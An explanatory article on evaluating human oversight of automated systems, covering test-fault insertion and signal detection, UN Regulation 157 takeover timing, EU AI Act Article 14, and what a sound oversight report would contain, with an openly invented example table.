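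Adding ten test faults per 1,000 decisions would give B 250 test faults over 25,000 decisions, which take B about 56 hours. It would also triple the faults B meets, from 5 to 15 per 1,000 decisions, which could change B's behaviour. If B adjusted like the ideal observer in signal detection theory, B's criterion would shift by ln 3 ÷ 2.9, or 0.38. B would then catch 89 percent of faults instead of 80, and would wrongly stop 4.7 percent of correct actions instead of 2.0.

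The test would therefore overstate how well B performs when not being tested. Sensitivity (*d′*) would stay at 2.9, so it is the safer figure for predicting performance in ordinary work. An employer who inserted faults permanently would get the higher catch rate for real faults too, but also 27 more needless stops in every 1,000 decisions.

Test faults can also mislead because engineers can insert only the errors they have thought of, while real systems fail in ways nobody expected. Operators may also learn to recognise a pasted image or a repeated recording, and start looking for tests instead of real faults. Drawing test cases from real past errors would help with both problems, though it would not cover kinds of error that have yet to occur.

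The method also suits remote operators better than safety drivers. A company could show a remote operator a recorded request and keep the answer from reaching a vehicle. A safety driver's mistake on a public road could injure someone, so most staged faults have to take place on a track or in a simulator, where the driver is likely to expect them.

### The takeover interval in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets a fixed time for takeovers. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation.

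When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand starts before beginning this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

The 10-second requirement applies to the car, which must keep driving safely while it waits, and is not a standard the driver has to pass. If takeover times followed the log-normal curve used earlier, with a median of 2.4 seconds, about 0.2 percent of drivers would need longer than 10 seconds. Others might be asleep or ill and never respond. The regulation allows for all these cases by requiring the car to stop itself if the driver does not take over.

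It helps drivers less when they respond quickly without understanding the traffic, because the car no longer protects them in the same way once they take control.

The regulation also uses a "competent and careful human driver" as a benchmark for the car. In situations that the text does not specify, manufacturers must show that the car reduces risk at least as well as this driver could. The UK government quotes this requirement in its assessment of such systems. In one of the regulation's models, when a vehicle cuts in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. In those 1.15 seconds, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 19 metres, and one at 130 km/h covers 42.

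These numbers help determine which collisions the car should be able to prevent, so the choice of model matters. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), a paper from the European Commission's research service, examined the regulation's two original models. Both assumed that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. The researchers' own model also brakes gently when a risk begins to develop, as a careful driver would, and fewer collisions counted as unpreventable under it. It also matched real traffic data best of the four models compared, though the researchers were testing their own design. They included it in a proposal to amend the regulation.

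The same omission affects supervisors' scores. A safety driver who slows the car before a conflict becomes dangerous gets no score for emergency reaction time, while one who waits and then brakes within half a second gets an excellent score.

### Effective oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 14 does not set a required response time or a minimum rate for catching errors.

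The EU AI Act sets a minimum number of human overseers only for remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. If each person independently caught 80 percent of wrong matches, together they would catch 96 percent. The gain would be smaller if both found the same faces hard to tell apart, or if each relied on the other to look carefully.

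These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Act leaves most cars and aircraft to their own approval rules, so Article 14 will rarely apply directly to safety drivers or pilots.

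The wording of human oversight requirements is hard to test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments. A checklist might cover whether the operator has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An operator who often misses wrong outputs could still satisfy every item. An experiment would measure whether operators detect wrong outputs and correctly override them, and with enough faults included it would show that this operator does not.

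Experiments need money, time and people who know how to run them. Langer and colleagues also note that results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and that nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the test after changing its software or staff. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist result is unclear. But A's checklist result would be clear and wrong, so it would not prompt an experiment. Running a small experiment on every high-risk system would be a better safeguard than running a large one only in doubtful cases.

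The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes, and should not be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

### For and against fixed time limits

A fixed limit is easy to test because a laboratory can check whether a car waits 10 seconds, and two laboratories should get the same result. Manufacturers know what they have to build, and buyers can compare products. A vague duty has none of these advantages. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight could count as compliant, especially if a company justifies it afterwards.

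Setting the limit in advance also stops a manufacturer from choosing a convenient assumption about its own users. Boeing's assumed 4-second response to a 737 MAX failure helped to lower the failure's hazard classification. But a regulator could have chosen the same number, and pilots with a stick shaker running would still have needed longer. When every manufacturer uses the same official limit, their results are easier to compare, but any error in the limit affects all of them.

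The larger objection, which also applied to the 737 MAX, is that no single number suits every fault. A regulator could set separate limits for many situations, but each would need its own evidence, and situations nobody had listed would have no limit.

A time limit also doesn't measure whether operators decide correctly. Operator A, who answers in 2 seconds, would pass any limit above 2 seconds. Operator B would fail a 5-second limit even though they catch four out of five faults.

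Fixed times therefore work better as requirements on machines. A regulator can specify how long a system must stay safe while it waits for a person, and what it must do if nobody answers. These requirements are harder to meet for an aircraft than for a car, since an aircraft can't pull over. Designers of systems like aircraft have to rely more on people, so they need stronger evidence that people will respond correctly.

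A better standard for operators would be the share of faults they correctly stop within the time budget. To show with 95 percent confidence that trained operators catch at least 95 percent of a certain kind of fault, a regulator would need a test of 59 separate faults with no misses, or 93 with one miss. Either number is manageable in a simulator. The regulator would still have to decide whether the public can accept the remaining 5 percent, and the test would cover only the faults its designers had chosen.

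### Figures that a sound report would contain

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) describes a 2025 seminar at which one group proposed measures for evaluating oversight, including the system's performance with and without oversight, the operators' knowledge and mental load, and the time they take to resolve a problem. Another group noted that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement. Before it sees the results, a company should therefore state how bad it considers a missed fault and a needless stop.

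The table below shows what a usable report might contain, with invented results for a group of operators who perform like B:

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Operators and conditions | 40 trained operators, in their normal shifts |
| Start and end of timing | From the request appearing on screen to the operator's answer |
| Time budget | 20 s, after which the action goes ahead |
| Decisions and real faults | 50,000 decisions, 250 faults |
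| How the company found the faults | Two other people reviewed every decision |
| Real faults caught in time | 200 (80%, with a 95% interval of about 75 to 85%) |
| Real faults missed | 38 approved, 12 with a late answer or none |
| Correct actions wrongly stopped | 1,000 of 49,750 (2.0%) |
| Sensitivity and criterion | *d′* = 2.9, *c* = 0.6 |
| Response time | Median 7 s; slowest 5% above 16 s |
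| Inserted test faults, counted separately | 91 of 100 caught |
| Expected result with no operator | 250 faults, no needless stops |

The company should also break down the catch rate by type of fault and by hour of the shift, and give the number of faults in each group. An overall rate of 80 percent could mean that operators catch every obvious fault and none of the subtle ones. With only 250 faults, some groups would be too small for firm conclusions, but readers could see that from the counts.

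Anyone who wants a single score can calculate it from these figures, using their own weight for a missed fault, but they can't recover the figures from the score. For example, an inverse efficiency of 8.2 seconds could describe an operator who takes 8 seconds and is right 98 percent of the time, or one who takes 4.1 seconds and is right half the time.
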